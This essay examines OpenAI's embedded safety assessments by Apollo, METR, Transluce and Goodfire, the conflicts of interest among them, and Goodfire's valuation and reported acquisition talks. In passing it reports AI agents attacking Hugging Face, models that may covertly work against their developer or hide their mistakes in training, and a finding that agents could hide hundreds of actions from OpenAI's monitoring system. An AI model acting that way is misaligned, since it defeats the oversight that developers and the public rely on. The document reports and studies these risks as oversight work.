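In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access," after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how they misbehave, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Embedded assessors work inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to information it doesn't release.

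| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour, approved staff |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run |
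| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models and their written reasoning, selected evaluations, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, including signals from inside the model during training |

Of the four tasks, only Goodfire's includes improving the models. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's researchers will practise "model forensics," analysing a model's internal computation during training to find problems that ordinary monitoring may miss. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some. Zvi writes that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI."

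Apollo and Transluce will report to the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

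Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot that starts in early December. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

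Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI, which will provide computing, devices and a workspace. Goodfire has not disclosed whether OpenAI is paying it. According to Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's 2025 policy on outside testing, OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to the results. The policy is a year older than the embedded assessments, so it doesn't show what Goodfire receives.

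Apollo and Transluce have more freedom to describe the limits on their work than some outside evaluators had earlier in the year. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. In a second exercise that ended in August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo and Transluce can now explain publicly how such removals affect their conclusions.

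The new terms still fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like." Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

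### Improving a model and judging it

Suppose Goodfire finds that an OpenAI model has begun to hide its mistakes during training, and recommends a fix. If OpenAI later asks whether the model is honest, Goodfire will be judging its own fix and will have a commercial reason to find that it worked. Its tools may also miss whatever they missed the first time, especially if OpenAI has trained the model on the same interpretability signals.

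This conflict is less serious for OpenAI's engineers than for the public, because OpenAI has mainly asked Goodfire for help, and an engineer doesn't need an independent person to fix a bug. But OpenAI also presents Goodfire as one of four independent assessors, so a reader could easily take its involvement as evidence that someone impartial has checked the models.

Dividing the work among four organisations helps, because Apollo can test models that Goodfire has helped to fix. But Apollo has a milder version of the same conflict. It has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their controls. It also sells Watcher, its monitor for coding agents.

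### Depending on OpenAI for access

An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid embarrassing its host. Suppose that OpenAI pays Goodfire $5 million a year, and that publishing an unfavourable finding would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. Publication would cost Goodfire, on average:

(0.40 − 0.10) × $5,000,000 = $1,500,000

Goodfire would also lose white-box access to models that it can't study anywhere else. FAR.AI's 10% limit on revenue from AI developers reduces financial dependence on them, but not dependence on them for access to models.

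An inspector that refuses payment can still depend on the developer's goodwill. Transluce plans a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but hasn't finalised the details with OpenAI, so it needs OpenAI's goodwill while it writes its first report. To limit the pressure, Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee.

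These rights don't protect the employees whom assessors need to hear from. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Zvi writes that the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration. He adds that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage others from talking. All three regard the new programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

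### Anthropic's shares in Goodfire

Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another start-up, according to IT之家. Goodfire raised $50 million that April. If Anthropic paid the share price of that round, its stake was less than 2%, because Goodfire must have been worth more than the $50 million it had just raised. Goodfire's February 2026 funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, lists nine investors "and others." Anthropic is not among the nine, but it could be one of the others.

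Such a small stake normally gives an investor little influence. If Goodfire is a Delaware company, a stake below 2% would also be too small for Anthropic to sue on its own under the public benefit rules. The shares could still damage Goodfire's credibility as an inspector of AI models. OpenAI could dismiss an unfavourable report on its models because a competitor partly owns Goodfire, and outsiders would have a reason to discount Goodfire's praise of Anthropic's models.

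OpenAI also has to protect its secrets. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report on METR and Redwood's summer exercise, notes that developers fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. In that exercise, the evaluators used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building. Such controls protect files, but a Goodfire researcher who has seen which training method works at OpenAI will still remember it when another developer asks for advice. Selling to several developers would therefore create a larger conflict of interest than Anthropic's stake in Goodfire does.

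Goodfire's links to OpenAI may bias an assessment in OpenAI's favour. Goodfire says its staff include founding members of OpenAI's interpretability efforts, and former employees of a start-up often keep shares in it. Goodfire could address this by disclosing any such holdings and excluding the holders from the assessment.

### The possibility of a sale

The critic's prediction that a developer would buy Goodfire raises a problem even if no sale happens, because a company that hopes to sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to be useful and discreet. Working inside OpenAI also lets Goodfire show a potential buyer what its staff and tools can do.

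The reported decision to stay independent suggests that Goodfire's managers were not eager to sell at the time. They could change their minds after a higher offer or a bad year, and investors may want a return sooner than the managers do. Goodfire and OpenAI could reduce the conflict by disclosing any new talks and agreeing not to negotiate until some time after the assessment. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols, but these would address a possible acquisition only if they applied to companies as well as to individual researchers looking for jobs.

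### Comparison with financial auditing

Financial auditors once combined roles in a similar way. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricts the services that auditors may sell to the public companies they audit.

| Risk | Rule for auditors of US public companies | Closest published term at OpenAI |
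|---|---|---|
| The auditor judges its own work | It may not keep the client's books or design its financial systems | None for Goodfire, whose task includes both monitoring and improving models |
| Managers control the auditor's pay | The board's audit committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Transluce accepts no payment |
| Managers suppress a finding | The auditor reports to the audit committee | Transluce's full report goes to the board's safety committee |
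| The auditor can't get enough evidence | It has to reflect this in its opinion | Transluce and Apollo can explain how limits affected their work |
| An auditor hopes for a job with the client | The firm can lose the audit if a team member takes a top finance job there within a year | OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods |

By the criteria in this table, Transluce is closest to an auditor and Goodfire to a consultant, but Transluce lacks an auditor's legal position. The law requires public companies to have audits, whereas OpenAI chose its assessors and decides what they may see. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but that agreement is voluntary. Auditors can also check a company's accounts against detailed accounting standards. Transluce will document its working conditions using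 a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which is useful but can't be used to decide how well aligned a model has to be.

Few people can study the activations of a frontier model, so copying the financial rules exactly might leave too few assessors. But Sarbanes-Oxley separates advising from auditing client by client, so an accounting firm may advise one company and audit another. Under the same rule, Goodfire could help OpenAI improve its models and assess those of a developer it doesn't advise. It would need strict controls on confidential information, because it would be assessing a client's competitor. Goodfire would also be a poor choice to assess Anthropic's models while Anthropic owned shares in it.

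### What outsiders can learn from the inside

Despite these conflicts, inside access can reveal problems in systems, such as internal monitoring, that researchers cannot examine by testing a public model. In the summer exercise, METR and Redwood sent one researcher each, and OpenAI let them see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times, they found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

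METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also used information that only developers could provide. Participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so the public report contains less than METR saw.

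Interpretability researchers have even more to gain from access during training. Goodfire can find a feature associated with deception in a finished model, but it cannot tell when the feature appeared. With a series of checkpoints, it can look for when the feature became stronger and then examine the training data from that period. OpenAI could correct the cause before training finished, and Goodfire could find out whether methods it developed on open models work on frontier ones.

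Assessors also need enough time to use their access. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Goodfire's researchers will be able to use Silico's research agent but will still have to check its work.

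The public benefit depends on what assessors may publish. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to study. If Goodfire has accepted a similar restriction, its researchers could learn a great deal about how frontier models develop, while other interpretability researchers would have to wait for OpenAI to release those models.

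## How investors value a research platform with little disclosed revenue

OpenAI's talks with Goodfire put a rough price of more than $5 billion on the company, four times the valuation investors had agreed to in February 2026. Goodfire hasn't disclosed its revenue, so outsiders can't do the usual check of comparing either figure with sales. Most of the price seems to be based on what the research might become, or on the people doing it.

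### Three funding rounds and a reported approach

The venture firm Lightspeed led Goodfire's first funding round (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Menlo Ventures led the second, and B Capital led the third.

| Date | Event | Money raised | Valuation | Source of the valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed round | $7 million | Not disclosed | – |
| April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | $200 million | Contrary Research |
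| February 2026 | Series B | $150 million | $1.25 billion | Goodfire |
| November 2026 | Report of OpenAI's acquisition talks | None | More than $5 billion | The Information |

The three rounds add up to $207 million. Techmeme's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, gives a total of $209 million. Goodfire may therefore also have taken small investments between rounds. No later round is on record.

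If both valuations include the new money, as is usual, the Series A investors bought 25% of Goodfire and the Series B investors bought 12%. Goodfire's shares were worth $200 million in total after the Series A and $1.1 billion just before the Series B, a 5.5-fold rise in under ten months. The $200 million figure, which comes from Contrary Research, also gives a better estimate of Anthropic's stake, about 0.5% for its $1 million.

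The price in the table's last row comes from a reported proposal, and nobody paid it. The Information reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were investigating how its AI had caused security breaches. In IT之家's account of the same report, unnamed people familiar with the talks say a senior OpenAI executive proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. Goodfire's leaders saw more long-term value in independence. Yicai's *OpenAI据悉曾考虑以超50亿美元收购初创公司Goodfire* (2026), a one-paragraph notice from a Chinese financial news service, repeats the claim without confirming it.

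It isn't clear whether OpenAI made a formal offer, or whether it would have paid in cash or shares. A buyer in a security crisis may also pay more than an investor would. Goodfire's last confirmed valuation is therefore still $1.25 billion.

### The revenue that would justify the price

Investors often value a software company at a multiple of its ARR. They accept a higher multiple when they expect revenue to grow quickly. At 25 times ARR, an illustrative figure for a fast-growing company, Goodfire would need:

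$1,250,000,000 / 25 = $50,000,000 a year

$50,000,000 / $12,000 ≈ 4,170 Silico seats

Fifty engagements at $1 million each, renewed every year, would do the same. The answer also depends heavily on the multiple.

| Multiple of ARR | ARR needed for $1.25 billion | Silico seats | ARR needed for $5 billion | Silico seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $125 million | 10,420 | $500 million | 41,670 |
| 25 | $50 million | 4,170 | $200 million | 16,670 |
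| 50 | $25 million | 2,080 | $100 million | 8,330 |

If each customer bought five seats, 4,170 seats would mean about 830 customers. A successful developer tool could have that many, but Goodfire announced the Series B two months before it released Silico, so seats must have contributed little or nothing to its revenue at the time.

Ember's revenue can't easily explain the 2025 valuation either. At the same multiple, a $200 million valuation requires $8 million in annual revenue, or about 160 customers running Ember's larger model at the usage cap all year. Contrary Research reported in August 2025 that Ember's token volume was nearly tripling every month, as hundreds of researchers used it. But growth that fast can only come from a small base, because tripling every month for a year means growing more than 500,000-fold.

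### The value of being able to stop

Investors can reasonably pay more than current revenue justifies if a company has a small chance of becoming enormously valuable. Platform option value is the part of the price they pay for the chance that a company's technology becomes widely used infrastructure, even if they don't expect it to. Suppose Goodfire had $10 million of ARR in February 2026. At 25 times ARR, that would account for $250 million of the price, and the new cash for another $150 million. The remaining $850 million would be platform option value.

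A simple example shows how research with no revenue can be worth that much. Suppose that $150 million pays for research with a 20% chance of producing a platform worth $5 billion. If the research fails, the company's remaining tools and contracts are worth $0.1 billion. If it succeeds, building the platform costs another $500 million. An investor who had to commit both sums at the start would expect to gain, in billions of dollars:

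0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.15 − 0.5 = 0.43

An investor who could wait for the result would spend the $500 million only after a success:

0.2 × (5 − 0.5) + 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.83

The right to stop investing is worth $400 million, because four times out of five it saves $500 million. Venture investors get this right by funding a company in rounds. Those who put $150 million into Goodfire don't have to join the next round if the research disappoints them.

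These figures are invented, and the 20% matters most.

| Chance of success | Both sums committed | Right to stop after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$0.06 billion | $0.39 billion |
| 20% | $0.43 billion | $0.83 billion |
| 30% | $0.92 billion | $1.27 billion |
| 40% | $1.41 billion | $1.71 billion |

With the right to stop, each extra percentage point in the chance of success adds $44 million. The chance of success has to be about 26% to reach the $1.1 billion at which investors valued Goodfire before adding their cash. If a successful platform were worth $10 billion instead of $5 billion, a 12% chance would be enough. Nobody has a record of similar research programmes that they could use to tell a 12% chance from a 26% one, so two well-informed investors could disagree about Goodfire's value by hundreds of millions of dollars.

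The example is also generous to the company in two ways. It ignores the wait for results. If everything after the first $150 million happened five years later and investors discounted it at 10% a year, the $0.83 billion would shrink to $0.46 billion. It also assumes that investors can recognise a failure. The dispute over Cammarata's neurons shows how long researchers can disagree about whether an interpretability result is important. If half of the failures looked like successes and the company spent the $500 million on them anyway, the expected loss would be:

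0.8 × 0.5 × $0.5 billion = $0.2 billion

A company that tests its research on paying clients may find out sooner that a method doesn't work, and can then stop developing it. Client work can therefore make the research more valuable, although it can also compete with it for staff. But clients can only test methods that are ready to use, and the most valuable research may take years to reach that point.

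### What investors said they were buying

Investors' published reasons for backing a company are meant to promote it, so they rarely include doubts. Investors still emphasize different reasons, and each reason depends on something different going well.

| Investor | Round | Main emphasis | What has to go well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed | Seed | A basic tool for AI developers | Developers pay to see and change a model's internals |
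| Menlo Ventures | Series A | Control for businesses, and the team | Businesses can't get the same control more cheaply |
| Anthropic | Series A | Safer AI | The methods work on powerful models |
| Work-Bench | Seed and Series A | The founders | The founders find a business, whatever it turns out to be |
| B Capital | Series B | A better developer tool, and scientific discovery | Understanding a model leads to improvements or findings that clients will buy |

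In 2024 Lightspeed's Nnamdi Iregbulem called Goodfire's tools "a fundamental primitive in AI development," meaning a basic part that other software would build on. In an announcement, Deng promised developers an alternative to expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting. This describes Ember, which Goodfire has since replaced.

Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures gave a similar reason in the Series A announcement, which SVDaily reproduced, saying that Goodfire would help businesses understand and control their AI systems. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* gives more weight to the people. It points out that Ho's previous company had passed $10 million in annual recurring revenue and that Goodfire employed some of the field's best researchers. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A* claims that these researchers wrote three of the field's most-cited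 papers.

Amodei gave safety as the reason for the investment, calling the field "among the best bets" for making AI models understandable and steerable. Because Goodfire publishes much of its work, Anthropic can benefit from better methods even if Goodfire never makes a profit. Anthropic's investment is therefore weak evidence that Goodfire will be a good business. The $1 million was only 2% of the round, and Goodfire probably gained more from Anthropic's name than from its money, though AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* called the investment's implications "enormous."

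Work-Bench, another venture firm, relied mainly on its personal knowledge of Ho. In *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire*, Chesley (2025) wrote that the firm had known him for more than seven years and had invested in his previous company. This kind of reason would still apply after almost any change of product. In *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*, Work-Bench again began with its long relationship with Ho, then praised the Alzheimer's finding and the reduction in hallucinations.

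Yanda Erlich, the B Capital partner quoted in the Series B press release, is a former executive at Weights & Biases. He said that thousands of teams used its product to track their experiments but couldn't understand why their models behaved as they did. He expected Goodfire to fill that gap and to extract the knowledge that models contain. His experience makes him better than most at judging what developers will buy. But those teams were paying for tracking, and their trouble understanding their models doesn't show how much they would pay for an explanation.

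By then Goodfire was calling itself a "neolab," a company that looks for research breakthroughs the largest AI developers have neglected. It planned to spend the new money on rethinking training, its platform and "green-field research," but didn't say how much would go to each. None of the investors publicly asked for a minimum amount of open-ended research, and Goodfire's managers still have to decide how much to do.

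Investors' stated reasons for backing the company changed as its valuation rose. A sceptic could say they found a new justification whenever the old product disappointed, while a supporter could say a research company is valuable because it can apply its methods to DNA if the market for chatbots turns out to be small. The published statements fit both views, and only sales from the newer products could show which is right.

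### Prices of other companies

Investors haven't paid high prices for interpretability in general. Contrary Research reports that Tilde had raised $8 million from Khosla Ventures by August 2025, and that Wisent had raised between £250,000 and £500,000. Goodfire has raised $209 million, about 26 times as much as Tilde. Goodfire had better-known researchers and larger partners, but its lead in funding doesn't come from reaching the market first, because Tilde released its SAE pipeline a week before Goodfire released Ember. Investors who expect one platform to become the standard also have a reason to put most of their money into the current leader.

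Goodfire looks much cheaper beside other research-first companies such as Mirendil, which former Anthropic researchers founded in early 2026 to build models that improve themselves with little human help. Inc. Russia reports that Mirendil raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion and was in talks three months later at $5 billion. Mirendil had just over 20 employees, so the higher valuation would be nearly $250 million per employee. It planned to release its main model early the following year.

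Ricursive Intelligence (2026) announced a $300 million round at a $4 billion valuation less than two months after its public launch. The company uses AI to design computer chips, and its founders created AlphaChip, a chip-design method that Google has used in four generations of its processors. Lightspeed, which had led Goodfire's first round, also led this one and cited the founders' calibre as one reason for investing. Goodfire was about 20 months old at its Series B and had worked with several clients, yet its valuation was less than a third of Ricursive's.

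This comparison shows that Goodfire's valuation was normal for its kind of company in early 2026, but not that it was right, since investors may have overvalued all of these companies. Mirendil also plans to sell a model, and Ricursive works on the supply of chips, so both are aiming at larger markets than the one for tools to study other people's models.

The older monitoring companies give a better idea of that market. Weights & Biases spent eight years building a widely used developer tool before the cloud company CoreWeave bought it in March 2025. At the list price in its 2022 note, about $4,800 a year, it would have needed roughly 10,420 paying users to reach $50 million in annual revenue. Goodfire would need fewer than half as many at Silico's higher price. The sale also suggests that a cloud company might eventually buy Goodfire if the AI developers don't. Cloud companies can profit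 from a tool that leads customers to rent more processors, even if the tool itself earns little.

### How a high price changes the company

A high valuation makes research cheaper for the people who already own the company. Goodfire gave up 12% of its shares for $150 million. At its 2025 valuation of $200 million, the same sum would have cost it 43%:

$150 million / ($200 million + $150 million) ≈ 43%

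The money also gives Goodfire more time for its research to produce results. If it spends $50 million a year, $150 million will last three years without any revenue. In the earlier example, a company that spent 100 researcher-months a year on open-ended work had a 13% chance of finding nothing in one year. Over three years, that chance falls to 0.2%. A company with only enough money for one year might reasonably decline to do the same research.

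But investors who pay a higher price also need the company to become more valuable. If the Series B investors want a return of 25% a year for five years, Goodfire has to be worth about $3.8 billion by then, or more if it issues new shares. Its growth will probably have slowed, and buyers might pay only 10 times ARR. Goodfire would then need $381 million in ARR, or about 31,800 seats.

Contrary Research estimates that the market for explainable AI will reach about $25 billion by 2030. $381 million is only 1.5% of that, but the category includes much more than interpretability, so the comparison isn't very reassuring. According to TBPN Digest's *Deedy Das on the Anthology Fund, competing with AI labs* (2025), Das suggests that founders start in markets worth about $50 million in revenue, which are too small for a company like Anthropic to bother with. Goodfire would have to win all of such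 a market to justify a $1.25 billion valuation at 25 times ARR, so it has to move into larger markets, where the AI developers are more likely to compete.

The need for a large market affects which research looks worthwhile. A personal-data detector built for one client can be a good product but make no difference to a company that needs hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A general method for training models could, so a high valuation gives Goodfire a reason to favour intentional design, even though it is riskier and more disputed. Large contracts with AI developers are also attractive. If each developer paid a hypothetical $30 million a year, Goodfire would need seven of them to reach the $200 million in revenue that supports a $5 billion valuation.

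A high price can also make a modest success look like a failure. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them take their money back before other owners receive anything. Goodfire hasn't published its terms, but suppose the Series B investors have this right and the company sells for $400 million. Their 12% stake would be worth $48 million, so they would take back their $150 million instead. The founders, staff and earlier investors would share the remaining $250 million, even though the company had sold for twice its 2025 valuation.

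Menlo's partner joined Goodfire's board after the Series A, so at least one investor has a direct say in such decisions. The reported choice to remain independent raises the target further. If the alternative was a guaranteed $5 billion, staying independent pays on average only if Goodfire can become worth considerably more. For example, if it would still be worth $0.1 billion after failing, it would need about a 25% chance of reaching $20 billion, which means $800 million in ARR at a multiple of 25. Goodfire would need less growth to justify staying independent if OpenAI's proposal was tentative, or if the managers also value things besides money, such as publishing their work and choosing their own clients.

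### Scarce talent and a buoyant market

A sceptic could attribute these prices to the scarcity of researchers rather than to the option value of a platform. Few people can do interpretability research on the largest models, and rich companies compete to hire them. TBPN Digest reports that top AI researchers were already receiving pay packages of $10 million a year in 2025. The Information's account of Altman's interest in Cammarata's work supports this explanation, since it suggests that OpenAI cared about particular researchers.

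Pay alone would struggle to account for $5 billion. A buyer could hire 50 researchers at $10 million a year for four years for:

50 × $10,000,000 × 4 = $2 billion

Most of a company's staff would cost far less than that. A buyer might pay extra to get a team that already works well together, to use its tools at once or to keep both away from competitors. It might also hire the people it wants without buying the company, which would be cheaper. Contrary Research warns that large technology companies often do this to AI start-ups. If Goodfire's value lies mainly in a few researchers, they can take much of it with them when they leave. That value would be harder to take away if it came from customers who depended on the platform.

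Acquisitions also feel cheap to a buyer whose own shares are expensive. Roof notes in *OpenAI Builds an M&A War Chest* that OpenAI used its stock to buy Io Products, a hardware start-up, for $6.5 billion while raising money at a valuation of $260 billion. The price was 2.5% of OpenAI's value, and $5 billion for Goodfire would have been about 1.9%. When a buyer pays in shares that may be overpriced, the headline figure is poor evidence of what it would pay in cash.

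The platform and talent explanations of Goodfire's valuation overlap, because a platform needs people who can build it, but they predict different things. If investors are paying for a platform, the valuation should increasingly follow the number of customers who renew. If they are paying for talent in a rising market, it should follow researchers' pay and the prices of other AI companies, and losing a few people could matter more than a year of good sales. Goodfire has published no renewal figures, and its valuation has risen during a boom in AI investment, so the talent explanation is at least as well supported as the platform one.

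The market may soon test these valuations. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic was holding its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, three days after the report of OpenAI's talks with Goodfire. A week later, in *AI #196*, he described a sharp fall in the stock market. If investors became more cautious and paid 10 times ARR instead of 25, a company with $50 million of ARR would be worth $500 million instead of $1.25 billion, even if it lost no customers. Goodfire has announced no new funding since the market fell.
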